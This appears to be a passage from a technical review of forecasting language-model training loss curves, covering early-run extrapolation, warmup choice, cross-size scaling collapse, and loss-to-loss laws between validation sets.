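A close match on a plot is only weak support for the fixed exponent of 1/2. In the imaginary run from earlier sections, whose exponent is 0.3, an inverse-square-root curve through the losses at 25 and 75 billion tokens predicts a loss of 2.184 nats at 500 billion. The true value is 2.155, and the error of 0.03 nats would be hard to see on a plot of the whole run. The forecast may also apply only to the planned length. In Defazio's settings for runs this long, the weight on the average rises gradually until the planned end, so a shorter run would follow a somewhat different curve.

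Zhou and colleagues reported more exact results in January for runs at a constant learning rate. Their models were mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. They trained a model of 2 billion parameters at four learning rates, fitted a power law with a floor to the losses over the first 120 billion tokens, and extended the curves to 200 billion. Three of the forecasts were close to the measured losses. At the lowest rate, 0.00008, the fitted curve kept falling steeply while the measured loss flattened.

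Zhou and colleagues explain that such a small learning rate changes the model too slowly, so its loss showed no clear sign of levelling off by 120 billion tokens. The first 120 billion tokens took 30,000 steps. At a rate of 0.00008, the learning rate summed over those steps equals the sum over 4,800 steps at 0.0005, another rate in their search, which would cover only about 19 billion tokens. By this measure, the fit included only the early part of learning, where a power law works badly and the floor has hardly begun to affect the loss.

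They then repeated the test with a model of 4 billion parameters and a better learning rate. A curve fitted to the first 120 billion tokens predicted a loss of 2.066 nats at 500 billion, and the measured loss was 2.070. An error of 0.2% is very good for a fourfold extrapolation, although it comes from a single run. Both losses are for a model whose learning rate had not yet decayed. Zhou and colleagues later lowered the rate over another 100 billion tokens while also switching to higher-quality data. The constant-rate curve does not account for either change.

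### Choosing a warmup from three short runs

The runs with the lowest loss early on do not always finish with the lowest loss. For example, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that at high peak learning rates a longer warmup slows early progress but can lead to a lower loss much later.

They explain this with a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature h, one step at learning rate η multiplies the loss by (1 − ηh)². If ηh is just below 2, this factor is almost 1, so the error in that direction hardly shrinks at the peak rate. During the warmup, the rate passes through lower values that shrink the error much faster. A longer warmup therefore helps in steep directions but slows progress in flat ones. A law that measures progress only by the summed learning rate would leave out the benefit and always predict that the shortest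 warmup is best.

Their formula for a warmup of W steps and a run of T steps has a term for each effect:

L(W, T) = L_∞ + A·τ^(−p) + K·τ^(−q)·(W + w₀)^(−s), with τ = T − W/2

τ is the number of steps at the peak rate that would give the same summed learning rate. Lengthening the warmup reduces τ and so raises the A term, while the factor (W + w₀)^(−s) lowers the K term. The small constant w₀, fixed at 32 steps, keeps the formula finite for runs without warmup. The other six constants have to be fitted separately for each model size and peak rate.

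Topollai and Choromanska trained models of about 60, 100 and 350 million parameters on C4 for 128,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens, with a constant learning rate after the warmup. They tested 33 combinations of model size and peak learning rate, each with a range of warmups. They fitted the formula to checkpoints from the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose a warmup for runs of 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 128,000 steps. On average, the loss with the chosen warmup was 0.0023 nats higher than with the best one tested, compared with 0.0138 nats higher for a standard warmup of 1,000 steps and 0.0126 nats higher for a warmup of 10% of the run.

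These results confirm that ranking warmups is easier than predicting their losses. Even within the data used for the fit, the formula's typical error was 0.005 nats, about twice the average excess loss from its choices of warmup. Fitting the differences in loss between warmups, instead of the losses themselves, reduced that average excess to 0.0016 nats.

Those fits all used the full range of warmups, which few engineers would have the budget to test. Topollai and Choromanska therefore repeated the fits with three runs per combination. The formula still beat both standard warmups, but fitting the losses themselves now worked better than fitting the differences between runs, because subtracting one run from the others left only two curves for fitting five constants.

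In the longest test, they took three runs of a 100-million-parameter model with a smaller batch size, fitted the first 50,000 steps and chose warmups for runs of up to a million. The final losses after a million steps were:

| Peak learning rate | Loss with 1,000-step warmup | Loss with 10% warmup | Chosen warmup (steps) | Loss with chosen warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 800 | 3.311 |
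| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 125,900 | 3.338 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 451,100 | 3.303 |

Together, the three short runs used 15% as many steps as one long run. At the highest peak rate, the warmup calculated from the formula was nine times as long as the whole fitting window, and it gave a loss 0.011 nats lower than the 10% rule did. At the middle rate, the loss was only 0.002 nats lower, which could be seed noise. The table tests the recommended warmups but not the formula's predicted losses, which could be much less accurate over a twentyfold extrapolation.

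### When early fits work, and what breaks them

In the best of these forecasts, the fitting window began after the early transient and extended well into the slow part of the curve, the learning rate stayed constant or followed a known schedule, and the data did not change. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examines forecasting under less controlled conditions, using a benchmark of 682 real runs from pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and predicts its loss or reward at eight later points.

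Skill here is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of repeating the last observed value. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating that value, and a skill of 1 means it is perfect. For OPEN-1B, repeating the loss at 80 billion tokens would give an average error of about 0.10 nats, so a skill of 0.66 would mean an error of 0.03 to 0.04 nats.

On 150 pre-training runs, the best curve fitter was LC-PFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial learning curves, which scored 0.66. An ordinary power-law fit and a weighted average of several formulas scored no higher than 0.46, leaving more than half of the error. Large language models that were also given each run's settings, description and code did about as well as LC-PFN or slightly better, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70.

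A fit quickly gets worse when the window is too short. In a test on a mixed sample of runs, LC-PFN's skill fell from 0.48 with 20% of the run to 0.18 with 10% and −1.13 with 5%. Zhao and colleagues measured skill against repeating the value at 20% of the run, even when the forecast used less of it, so −1.13 means that LC-PFN's error was more than twice as large as that baseline's. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 with 10% of the run.

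Sparse logs similarly make predictions worse. On runs that volunteers uploaded to a public website, many of them for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, LC-PFN's skill was only 0.07. These logs had about 7 measurements in every 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the curated logs. Thinning the curated logs to the same density, with similar noise, reproduced 95% of the difference between the two sets in the error of the best possible fit.

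A window that is mostly warmup can mislead even if it contains many measurements, because a flat curve may only mean that the learning rate is still low. When warmup took up most of the window, giving Claude Opus 5 the description and code as well cut its error by about a third.

A curve fitted to the early part of a run cannot account for a change that comes later. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 36 pairs of runs of a 124-million-parameter model. The runs in each pair differed only in that the code for one froze the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens, after the first 20% of training. The run with the lower loss at 20% also finished with the lower loss in 46% of pairs, which is close to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were given a description of the change, picked the better run in every pair. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing the embeddings would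 raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

A planned decay or a switch to new data is the same kind of change. An engineer who knows about it can add a term to the formula, but has to estimate the size of the effect from other runs. Zhao and colleagues found that past runs are useful in general, as showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%.

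Early forecasts can also be good enough for choosing between runs even when the predicted losses are too rough to rely on. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pre-training runs, 85 runs in total, and in each group continued only the run for which GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the lowest final loss. On average, the chosen run's final loss exceeded the best in its group by less than 1% of the range between the group's best and worst. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs, choosing by forecast was no better than choosing the run that was ahead at the time.

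None of the methods could reliably predict that a run would fail. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. Even when the failure was only 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, and LC-PFN did no better than chance.

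## Does one law describe the curves of models of different sizes?

An engineer planning a large run usually has complete loss curves from smaller models. If the large model's curve will have the same shape, the engineer can use the smaller runs to estimate what an early forecast would miss, such as the effect of a learning-rate decay that has not started yet. To look for this shared shape, some researchers include model size as a variable in the formula, and others rescale the curves and check whether they coincide.

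### Kaplan's law for learning curves

The idea goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages linked from Reddit. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, with batches of 524,288 tokens and a cosine schedule that ended at zero. One formula covered the curves of all sizes:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (S_c/S_min)^(α_S)

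N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and S_min is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The fitted constants were α_N = 0.077, N_c = 6.5·10¹³, α_S = 0.76 and S_c = 2,100. The first term is the lowest loss that a model with N parameters can approach, and the second is the remaining loss above that level. Since S_c and α_S are the same for every model, the law implies that the loss curves of models of different sizes differ only by a constant vertical shift.

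The adjustment is needed because larger batches save steps but cost tokens. If S_min is the smallest number of steps that can reach a given loss, and D_min the smallest number of tokens, a run with batch size B needs S steps, where

(S/S_min − 1)·(B·S/D_min − 1) = 1

Calling D_min/S_min the critical batch size, B_crit, and solving for S_min gives

S_min = S/(1 + B_crit/B)

Kaplan and colleagues found that B_crit depends on the loss but not on model size, and is roughly 2·10⁸/L^(1/0.21) tokens. The loss therefore appears on both sides of the law, which has to be solved numerically. For a model of 100 million parameters, the floor is 2.80 nats, and the law gives a loss of 3.36 after 10,000 steps and 2.93 after 100,000. Between those points, B_crit grows from about 0.6 to 1.2 million tokens, so a tenfold increase in real steps is only a 6.7-fold increase in adjusted steps. The loss above the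 floor therefore falls with an exponent of about 0.63 in real steps, compared with 0.76 in adjusted steps.

The law has no entropy term, so its floor approaches zero as models grow. For a trillion parameters the floor is 1.38 nats, well below the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for the entropy alone, although the two figures come from different text. The law also has no term for the learning rate, even though the rate fell to zero during the runs. Kaplan and colleagues describe their fits as imperfect, particularly early in training. Qiu and colleagues conclude that real curves follow a sum of power laws only roughly, and that the curves of models of different sizes resemble each other much more closely than they resemble this formula.

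### Separate fits or one surface

A researcher with loss curves from several models can fit each curve separately and then look for a pattern in the constants. Luo and colleagues fitted the multi-power law separately to three model sizes. A researcher can also fit one surface, such as Kaplan's law or the Chinchilla form, to the checkpoints of all models at once.

Separate fits can reveal real differences between sizes, such as the changes in the early slowdown that Mircea and colleagues measured. But they also turn noise into apparent differences. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the floors for models of 160 million, 470 million, 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters are 2.49, 2.28, 2.17 and 2.11 nats. The last two differ by 0.06, which is less than the error of 0.1 in the floor of a close fit described in an earlier section. Separate fits could easily give the larger model the higher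 floor and produce a spurious difference in exponent.

Fitting a single surface to all the models lets them share constants. In the Chinchilla form, only the floor of the loss curve depends on model size, so four models need five constants instead of the twelve required to fit each curve separately, and a well-measured curve helps to determine the others. But the surface uses one exponent for all sizes, so it would hide any change in the exponent with size. Plotting the residuals for each model separately would reveal such a change, because the residuals of the smallest and largest models would drift in opposite directions as training continued.

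Researchers sometimes use such a law to predict the losses of models much larger than those they trained. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* trained models of those four sizes on 50 billion tokens, either in random order or in one of two orders based on quality scores, and then used the Chinchilla form to predict test losses. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the predicted loss was 2.762 with random order and 2.738 with the better of the other two. For 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the predictions were 2.895 and 2.824.

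The larger of these hypothetical runs would take about 70,000 times as much compute as the largest real one. Fits that match the data almost equally well can give widely different forecasts when extrapolated that far, so a gain of 0.024 is far too small to be reliable. The ordering is also a problem because, in the same study's smaller experiments, models that ended with high-scoring text improved sharply near the end. A Chinchilla fit to mid-run checkpoints would treat such an improvement as an effect of the number of tokens and extend it to longer runs.

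### Scaling collapse

Qiu and colleagues compared the curves directly, without choosing a formula for their shape. They rescaled each curve so that both the length of the run and the final excess loss equalled 1:

ℓ(x, N) = (L(x·D*, N) − E)/(L(D*, N) − E)

D* is the number of training tokens for a model with N parameters, and x is the fraction of the run completed. E is the loss floor shared by the whole family of models, estimated by fitting a power law to their final losses. The curves are said to collapse if they coincide after rescaling.

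Qiu and colleagues define two quantities to judge how closely the curves coincide. The collapse deviation Δ(x) is the standard deviation of ℓ across all sizes and seeds, divided by its mean. The noise floor σ(x, N) is the standard deviation of the excess loss across seeds for one model size, also divided by its mean. When Δ is no larger than σ, changing the model's size alters the rescaled curve no more than changing the seed alters the original curve.

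They trained transformers of 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next token in small generated images and in written records of chess games. The models had three layers and differed only in width. A third experiment used simpler networks on an artificial regression task. For each size, they first used runs with five seeds at a constant learning rate to estimate the compute-optimal training length, which gives the lowest loss for the compute used.

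With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of the run. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ fell below σ for up to the last half of training, which Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse. The curves must agree to some extent near the end, because every rescaled curve equals 1 at x = 1, but that alone would not keep Δ below σ for half of the run.

### Why power laws collapse

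For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the form of the loss. Suppose that

L(D, N) = E + D^(−μ) + N^(−ν)

with units chosen so that both coefficients equal 1. Training compute is approximately 6ND. With compute fixed, increasing N by 1% means reducing D by 1%, which raises the second term by μ·D^(−μ) percent and lowers the third by ν·N^(−ν) percent of a nat. At the best combination, these changes cancel:

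μ·D*^(−μ) = ν·N^(−ν)

With r = ν/μ, this becomes D*^(−μ) = r·N^(−ν). After a fraction x of the run, the excess loss is

(x·D*)^(−μ) + N^(−ν) = N^(−ν)·(r·x^(−μ) + 1)

At the end, x = 1 and the excess loss is N^(−ν)·(r + 1). Dividing one by the other cancels the only factor that depends on model size:

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

The ratio r also appears in Kaplan and colleagues' calculation that compute-efficient training should stop when the loss is α_N/α_S, or about 10%, above the model's floor, whatever the model's size. Their figure is low because α_S is much larger than α_N. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, r is 0.95, so the two terms are almost equal at the end of a compute-optimal run.

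Those constants also show how the collapse can fail. The table gives the rescaled loss after 10% of the run for three model sizes:

| Parameters | Compute-optimal tokens (billions) | Rescaled loss, compute-optimal length | Rescaled loss, 22.7 billion tokens for all | Rescaled loss, compute-optimal length but E set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.5 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 1 billion | 22.7 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.18 |
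| 10 billion | 203 | 1.64 | 1.90 | 1.09 |

If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the balance between the two terms changes with size and the curves separate. They also separate if the estimate of the floor, E, is wrong. Overestimating E by 0.1 nats would give values of 1.69, 1.75 and 1.95 for compute-optimal runs. In Qiu and colleagues' image experiments, the curves also failed to collapse when the offset was far from the fitted floor.

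The curves can coincide even if the runs are not compute-optimal. If every model trains for three times its optimal length, the token term shrinks by the same factor for all sizes, and the curves still coincide, with a smaller r. Collapse therefore shows that training length grows with model size at the right rate, but not that the length itself is optimal.

### Why decay makes the collapse tighter

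A decaying learning rate bends the curve so much that the formula for ℓ(x) no longer applies. The curves still collapse because they all bend in the same way. In the noise model that Qiu and colleagues use, the extra loss is proportional to the current learning rate times the variance of the gradients. They measured this variance in the image models and found that, for a given schedule, its ratio to the excess loss was nearly the same function of x for every model size. At any point in the schedule, noise therefore accounts for nearly the same share of the excess loss in every model. Changing the schedule multiplies all the excess losses by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling.

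This explains why decay preserves the collapse but not why it brings the differences below the seed noise. The differences fall that low because each curve is divided by its own final excess loss. Suppose an unlucky seed leaves a run's excess loss 2% too high both at x = 0.8 and at the end. Dividing one by the other removes the error. Only the noise that enters between x and the end remains, and low learning rates add little noise. If every curve were instead divided by the average final loss for its size, the 2% error would remain.

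The noise model predicts that Δ is proportional to √(η·(1 − τ̂)), where η is the current learning rate and τ̂ is the summed learning rate so far as a fraction of its final value. With a tenth of the run left, a schedule that falls linearly to zero is at 10% of its peak rate and has 1% of its summed rate left, so its predicted deviation is about a tenth of that for a constant schedule. The measured deviations in the image experiments followed this formula closely across several schedules.

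### How wrong settings break it

Even small mistakes in scaling the hyperparameters can separate the curves. The networks in these experiments used μP, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. When Qiu and colleagues instead used the same learning rate for regression networks of every width, the rescaled curves moved apart. The smaller networks' final losses were almost the same under both rules, so comparing only final losses would not have revealed the problem in those networks.

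In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues changed how fast the training length grew with model size, from N^1.02 to N^1.2. Over an eightfold range of sizes, this increases the ratio of the largest model's training length to the smallest's by about 45%. The final losses followed a slightly worse scaling law, but the curves clearly separated, with larger models' curves shifted downwards. They suggest choosing the exponent that gives the best collapse, because this uses every checkpoint rather than only the few with the lowest loss for their compute.

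Fitting each curve separately is a poor way to test whether the curves share a shape. A power law with a floor can closely fit curves of different shapes, and the fitted constants can differ even when the shapes are the same. Comparing rescaled curves avoids both problems, but it doesn't predict how high the next model's curve will be.

### Large language models

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they changed width, depth, batch size and weight decay together, as engineers do in practice. They found that the rescaled curves coincide if three things are the same for every size: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the optimiser's timescale,

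τ = B/(η·λ·D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of tokens. Because of the weight decay, old updates gradually fade, and τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which they last. In a 610-million-parameter model, changing η, λ or B had nearly the same effect on the shape of the curve if it changed τ by the same amount.

With 20 tokens per parameter and similar values of τ, the curves of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters roughly coincided, across a thousandfold range of compute. The curves of the Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter and in τ, did not coincide.

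Bergsma and colleagues then trained a family called Celerity, with five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They used three ratios of tokens to parameters:

| Tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 | Small differences early on, which they attribute to warmups of different relative length |
| 80 | Close collapse |
| 234 | Larger models diverged late in training |

The late divergence occurred only in the training loss, which fell unusually fast, while the held-out loss stayed in line with projections. The highest ratio is far above the usual compute-optimal value of about 20, so these results suggest that collapse does not require compute-optimal training lengths.

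The shared curve also helped the researchers find a fault. In the first 1.8-billion-parameter run at 234 tokens per parameter, even the smoothed loss did not visibly rise until after 90% of training. But it had begun to separate from the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, which occurred only with certain batch sizes on each device. The researchers fixed the error and restarted from before the separation, and the new run followed the reference curve.

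A run in progress has no final loss to divide by, so they divided by the value that best aligned the part of its curve between 25 and 50% of training with the smaller model's curve. That value is also a forecast of the final loss. In a test on choosing the weight decay, they stopped 1.7-billion-parameter runs at 30% of training and 3.3-billion-parameter runs at 10%, and picked the setting with the lowest forecast. At both sizes, the final loss with that setting was almost as low as with the best one. Picking the setting with the lowest loss when the runs were stopped worked for the 3.3-billion-parameter model but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

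For these forecasts, they replaced the measured reference curve with a formula:

ℓ(x) ∝ (1.001/(x + 0.001))^0.05 + b·(η(x) + 0.1)^q

Here η(x) is the learning-rate schedule. The constant b varies as a power law in τ, and q as a power law in tokens per parameter, but neither depends on model size. Constants fitted to 111-million-parameter models closely predicted the rescaled curve of a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Letting b and q vary this way reduced the error by two thirds compared with fixed values, but the error was still about twice that of fitting b and q to each curve separately.

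Collapse also occurs outside language models. In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained image-generating diffusion models at a constant learning rate and with 200 image tokens per parameter. They ran four seeds for each of three sizes, from 60 to 250 million parameters. The differences between sizes fell to the level of the noise between seeds within the first 15% of training and stayed there. They conclude that their models are compute-optimal or nearly so, but the curves would also have collapsed if every size had been trained for the same multiple of its optimal length.

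### What to subtract, and how far the shape can be extended

The studies disagree about whether to subtract the irreducible loss. Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting an estimate of it, whereas Bergsma and colleagues got theirs by subtracting nothing and dividing by the final loss. By the Chinchilla arithmetic in the table above, subtracting nothing should have made the curves differ. Subtracting nothing would be correct under Kaplan's law, which has no entropy term, but that isn't a good reason to think that text has no entropy. The value that aligns a set of curves best is therefore not a safe estimate of the irreducible loss.

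Bu and colleagues let the data decide. The subtracted value is the constant L₀ in their law, given earlier, and they fit it separately from the irreducible loss. They also fit a starting step, so that x = 0 comes after the initial transient. Convex optimisation theory suggests a formula for the shape Φ(x) as well:

Φ(x) ∝ a + 1/(I(x) + Q) + R·s(x)

s(x) is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak, I(x) is the area under s up to x, and a, Q and R are fitted constants. The middle term describes progress with the summed learning rate, and the last one describes noise at the current rate.

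They predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model from models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, with an error below 0.5% throughout and 0.16% on average. When they started at step zero, the average error rose to 0.71%, and when they also subtracted the irreducible loss, as Qiu and colleagues do, it rose to 1.06%. However, the extrapolation was short, because with tokens proportional to parameters, the 7-billion-parameter run needed less than three times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

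Bu and colleagues ran a longer test on published curves from Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (80 billion active per token) and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. They fitted the shape to five smaller models and to the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints. They took the final loss from Microsoft AI's own law, 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10²²)^(−0.177), where C is the training compute. The predictions for the other 92 checkpoints were off by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most, over a roughly 130-fold extrapolation in compute.

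The final loss was within 0.3% of the prediction. Under that law the final loss is about 0.80, and only 0.11 of this is above the floor, so an error of 0.3% in the loss is about 2% of the part above the floor. The forecast is still very accurate, but it depended on a series of smaller models trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, matching schedules and the same amount of repeated data. An engineer would have to plan that series before starting the large run.

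## Does a law fitted on one validation set hold on another?

Every forecast so far applies to the loss on one kind of text, and the same checkpoint has different losses on news, code and legal documents. In most published tests, a power law with a floor fits the loss on each kind of text, but with different constants. If the training data stay the same, a few measurements are usually enough to convert one set of constants into another.

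### Why the constants depend on the text

The floor includes the entropy of the validation text, which is lower for repetitive text such as code than for varied prose. It also includes whatever the model never learns about that text from the training data. The coefficient reflects how much of the text the model still has to learn at a given point.

The exponent depends on how soon the model meets the patterns in the validation text. Hutter's memorising learner, described earlier, can be extended to show this. Suppose the k-th pattern has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+z)) in the training data and k^(−(1+w)) in the validation text. After n examples, the learner has probably met the first n^(1/(1+z)) patterns. The remaining patterns have a total probability in the validation text proportional to

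n^(−w/(1+z))

With z = 0.43, the exponent is 0.30 on text like the training data (w = 0.43), but only 0.14 on text that uses rare patterns more often (w = 0.2).

Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form separately to six datasets, each time measuring the loss on the kind of data the models had trained on. The fourth column below is calculated from their constants:

| Dataset | Content | Floor (nats per token) | Data term at 10 billion tokens | Token exponent |
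|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | Code | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematics and science | 1.33 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Educational and synthetic text, some code | 1.55 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 2.00 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| SlimPajama | Web pages, books, papers, code | 2.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.15 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The floors differ by a factor of 2.5, but the token exponents are almost equal. The training and validation text changed together, so the table can't show the effect of each separately.

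### Comparing losses across tokenisers

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the loss. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token is higher even if the model predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte removes this effect:

bits per byte = L/(0.693·b)

A loss of L nats per token equals L/(b ln 2) bits per byte, where b is the average number of bytes per token in the validation text. A model with a loss of 2.6 nats per token and 4.4 bytes per token has a loss of 0.85 bits per byte. That is better than a model with a loss of 2.3 nats per token and 3.8 bytes per token, which has a loss of 0.87 bits per byte.

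Within one run, b is constant for a given validation set, so converting the loss to bits per byte multiplies the floor and the coefficient by the same number and leaves the exponent unchanged. Code and prose still have different floors after the conversion because they are not equally predictable.

### How one loss predicts another

Suppose the losses on texts x and y both follow a power law in the same training tokens:

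L_x = E_x + A_x·D^(−α_x)

L_y = E_y + A_y·D^(−α_y)

Solving the first equation for D gives D = ((L_x − E_x)/A_x)^(−1/α_x). Substituting this into the second gives

L_y − E_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ, with κ = α_y/α_x and K = A_y/A_x^κ

The excess loss on text y is proportional to the excess loss on text x raised to the power κ, where κ is the ratio of y's scaling exponent to x's. On logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line with slope κ. If κ is 1.1, halving the excess loss on x divides the excess loss on y by about 2.14.

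The number of tokens no longer appears in the relation. The same derivation works if D stands for the summed learning rate or any other measure of progress, as long as the measure is the same for both texts. A learning-rate decay can therefore bend both loss curves and still leave the relation between them straight.

But the slope depends heavily on the estimated floors. Take two texts that both have an exponent of 0.3 and a coefficient of 1, so that κ is 1. If the estimated floor for y is 0.1 nats too low, the points at 10 and 100 billion tokens give a slope of 0.78 instead of 1. Earlier sections showed that the floor can easily be that far off even when the fit is close.

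### The first tests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues introduced these loss-to-loss laws in 2024. For each of their six datasets, they trained 88 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, plus one model of 3.3 billion parameters to test extrapolation. The largest models used about 20 times as much compute as any model used to fit the laws.

They first compared models trained on different datasets, pairing those with the same number of parameters and training tokens. The fitted κ was between 0.88 and 1.13 for every pair of datasets, and K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. Although κ was close to 1, straight-line fits to the losses extrapolated substantially worse.

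These comparisons involve many model sizes, which creates a problem for the Chinchilla form. Its excess loss is the sum of a model-size term and a data term, and raising that sum to the power κ does not give another sum of the same kind unless κ is 1. They therefore used

L(N, D) = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

Raising this excess to the power κ multiplies α and β by κ, so both exponents should change by the same ratio from one dataset to another. Between FineWeb-Edu and StarCoder, the ratio of the separately fitted model-size exponents is 1.10, which matches the fitted κ, but the ratio of the token exponents is only 1.02. Errors in the fits could explain the gap. Even so, a κ measured across model sizes may not be the right one for a single run.

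The relation greatly reduced the number of runs needed for a new dataset. With only eight models on the new data, translating an existing law gave an R² of 0.986 to 0.991 over all 88 models. Fitting a new law to the same eight gave 0.450 to 0.975.

They also scored each model on text it had not trained on, which bears more directly on whether a law carries over between validation sets. Most relations between losses on the text datasets were nearly linear. An exception was models trained on FineWeb, which contains little code. As their loss on web pages fell, their loss on code improved less and less, levelling off well above what models trained on code could reach.

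Predictions for multiple-choice tests were less reliable. For these tests, the loss is measured only on the correct answer, given the question. For the 3.3-billion-parameter models, the better loss-to-loss method had an average error of 1.2% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but 10.2% on the science questions of ARC-Easy. A law fitted directly to the eight small models had errors of 2.1% and 16.8%, respectively.

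### What shifts the relation

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which choices change the relation between two losses of the same model. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, with 200 to 800 per configuration taken throughout training, so their results bear more directly on loss trajectories than those from finished models. They changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints lay on the old line:

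| Change | Effect on the relation |
|---|---|
| Training data | Large shift |
| Tokeniser (with losses in bits per byte) | Small shift |
| Architecture: transformer or Mamba, which processes text through a running state | Small shift |
| Model size | Negligible |
| Context length: 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Cosine or WSD schedule, learning rate, weight decay | Negligible |

The schedule's negligible effect agrees with the derivation, in which the measure of progress cancels out. But for the last three rows, Mayilvahanan and colleagues judged the lines by eye from plots, without fitting them, so small shifts could have gone unnoticed. The power law also did not fit some losses early in training. One group of published models deviated clearly from the others, perhaps because these models used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them.

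The effect of the training data is easy to see in the losses of three Mamba models with 421 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The columns are validation sets:

| Trained on | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | RefinedWeb | SlimPajama | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.66 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.85 | 3.61 | 4.13 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.76 | 3.50 | 2.75 |

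The best training set depends on the validation set. Training on FineWeb-Edu gives the lowest loss on FineWeb-Edu text but the highest on SlimPajama. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found that switching the validation set can change which of two training corpora seems to improve models faster. Comparing corpora therefore requires several validation sets. A comparison of two learning rates on the same corpus is less likely to depend on the validation set.

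*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) seems to contradict the large effect of training data. It compared several strategies for expanding the training data, and runs from all strategies and model sizes fell on a single curve of task results against validation loss in bits per byte. These strategies may have changed the kind of text much less than replacing the whole corpus does. The task results were also averages, which could hide shifts on individual tasks.

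### An average over domains is not a power law

Most validation sets mix several domains, such as news, code and scientific papers. Even if the loss on each domain follows a power law exactly, their average does not, unless the exponents are equal. Take two equally weighted domains with exponents of 0.2 and 0.6, and let both have an excess loss of 1 nat at 1 billion tokens. With D in billions, the average excess is

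½·(D^(−0.2) + D^(−0.6))

Its local exponent is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, weighted by each domain's share of the remaining excess:

| D (billions) | Excess, exponent 0.2 | Excess, exponent 0.6 | Average excess | Local exponent of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.063 | 0.231 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.21 |

The domain whose loss falls faster soon has little excess loss left, so the average increasingly follows the slower domain. The same arithmetic applies within a domain, where the loss is an average over individual tokens.

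The problem would be hard to see in an ordinary fit. A power law with a floor that passes through the average loss at 10, 63 and 400 billion tokens stays within about 0.001 nats of the average between those points. But its exponent is 0.35, which matches neither domain's exponent, and its floor is 0.06 nats too high. At 10 trillion tokens, it overestimates the loss by about 0.012 nats.

Fitting each domain separately and then averaging the curves avoids this error. Adaptive Data Optimization, a method covered in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), fits a power law with its own floor to each domain's training loss during a run. It uses the fits to sample more from domains whose loss is falling quickly because of their own data. But changing the mixture changes the curves. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the loss on a domain also depends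 in a complex way on the weights of all the other domains. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) therefore includes the mixture weights in its formula and fits a separate law for each target domain.

### Do all domains improve together?

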